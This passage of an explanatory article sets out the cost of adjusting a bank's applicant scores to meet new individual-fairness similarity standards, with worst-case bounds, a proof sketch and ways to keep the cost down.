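Either new standard costs 1/12 on its own. Under the first, the bank moves W and X closer together, and likewise Y and Z. But this widens the gap between X and Y to 1/2, which the old standard forbids. To keep the old standard as well, the bank has to move W and Z inward by 1/6 each, which doubles the cost.

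If the bank doesn't know which new standard will apply and wants scores that satisfy both, all three gaps must shrink to 1/6. W and Z can then differ by only 1/2, and the cost triples from the original 1/12 to 1/4.

### The worst cases

Shah proves that, for a group of n people, keeping the old standard can multiply the cost by at most n/2, rounded down. Committing to scores before the new standard is known can multiply it by at most n − 1. The example with four applicants reaches both limits, with factors of 2 and 3. For 1,000 people, the limits are 500 and 999.

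The proof follows a chain of links from one person to another. Suppose a new standard on its own requires no score to move by more than r. Along any unbroken stretch of links from that standard, the gap between the scores at the two ends exceeds the stretch's total limit by at most 2r, because moving each score by at most r would remove the excess. Links from the old standard add no excess, since the scores already satisfy them. The total excess along the chain is therefore at most 2r times the number of stretches, and no score has to move by more than half of that.

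With one new standard, at least one old link must separate each stretch from the next. A chain through n people has n − 1 links, so it can have at most ⌊n/2⌋ stretches. With several possible new standards, each link can belong to a different standard from the link before it, so there can be as many as n − 1 stretches.

Shah shows that disagreement about two features can produce the worst case. For example, a bank might have 1,000 applicants in a line, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, where each applicant differs from the next in either income or debt, alternately. Neighbours who differ in income count as similar if judges decide that income matters less, and likewise for debt. If similar people must get equal scores, either decision alone moves scores by only about 0.0005. To satisfy both possible decisions, the bank must give everyone a score of 0.5.

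### What keeps the cost down

No change can cause a loss of more than 0.5, because giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies any standard. The factors therefore reach the hundreds only when the original loss is tiny.

A minimum tolerance also limits how much keeping the old standard or committing early can multiply the cost. Scores can never differ by more than 1, so a chain matters only if its limits add up to less than 1. If every limit is at least c, such a chain has fewer than 1/c links. The smaller of the two median tolerances that Shah measured was 0.039. With c at that value, keeping the old standard multiplies the cost by at most 13 and committing early by at most 25, however large the group. This helps banks that use one fixed tolerance for all similar pairs. Under the Lipschitz condition, very similar people have limits close to zero, so there may be no useful minimum.

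The factor for committing early has another cap if people's features lie within a bounded region and one tolerance covers every pair that counts as similar. If there are d features and no possible metric puts two people more than m times the similarity threshold apart, the factor is at most 2P − 1, where P is (1 + 2m)^d rounded down. When m is 2, the cap is 49 for two features but 156,249 for seven, the number of features Shah used to fit distances between defendants.

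A bank that knows both standards can use Shah's method to compute the exact relationship between the two costs instead of relying on these worst cases. In one example with six people, the new standard alone costs up to 0.08. The general factor of 2 would put the cost of keeping the old standard as well at up to 0.16, but the exact calculation gives a maximum of 0.10.

Asking questions first can avoid a lot of movement when the new standard is still uncertain. In the line of applicants, the bank only needs to know which kind of neighbours counts as similar, so it can ask repeatedly about one pair that differs in income and one that differs in debt. About 380 answers identify the right standard with 95% confidence, whether there are 10 applicants or 1,000. This assumes that the two candidate metrics are clearly separated and that answers follow the response formula Shah fitted to judgments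 about defendants.

The calculations cover only the people whose scores the bank is changing. If J applies afterwards, the bank needs a separate rule to give J a score that fits the new standard.
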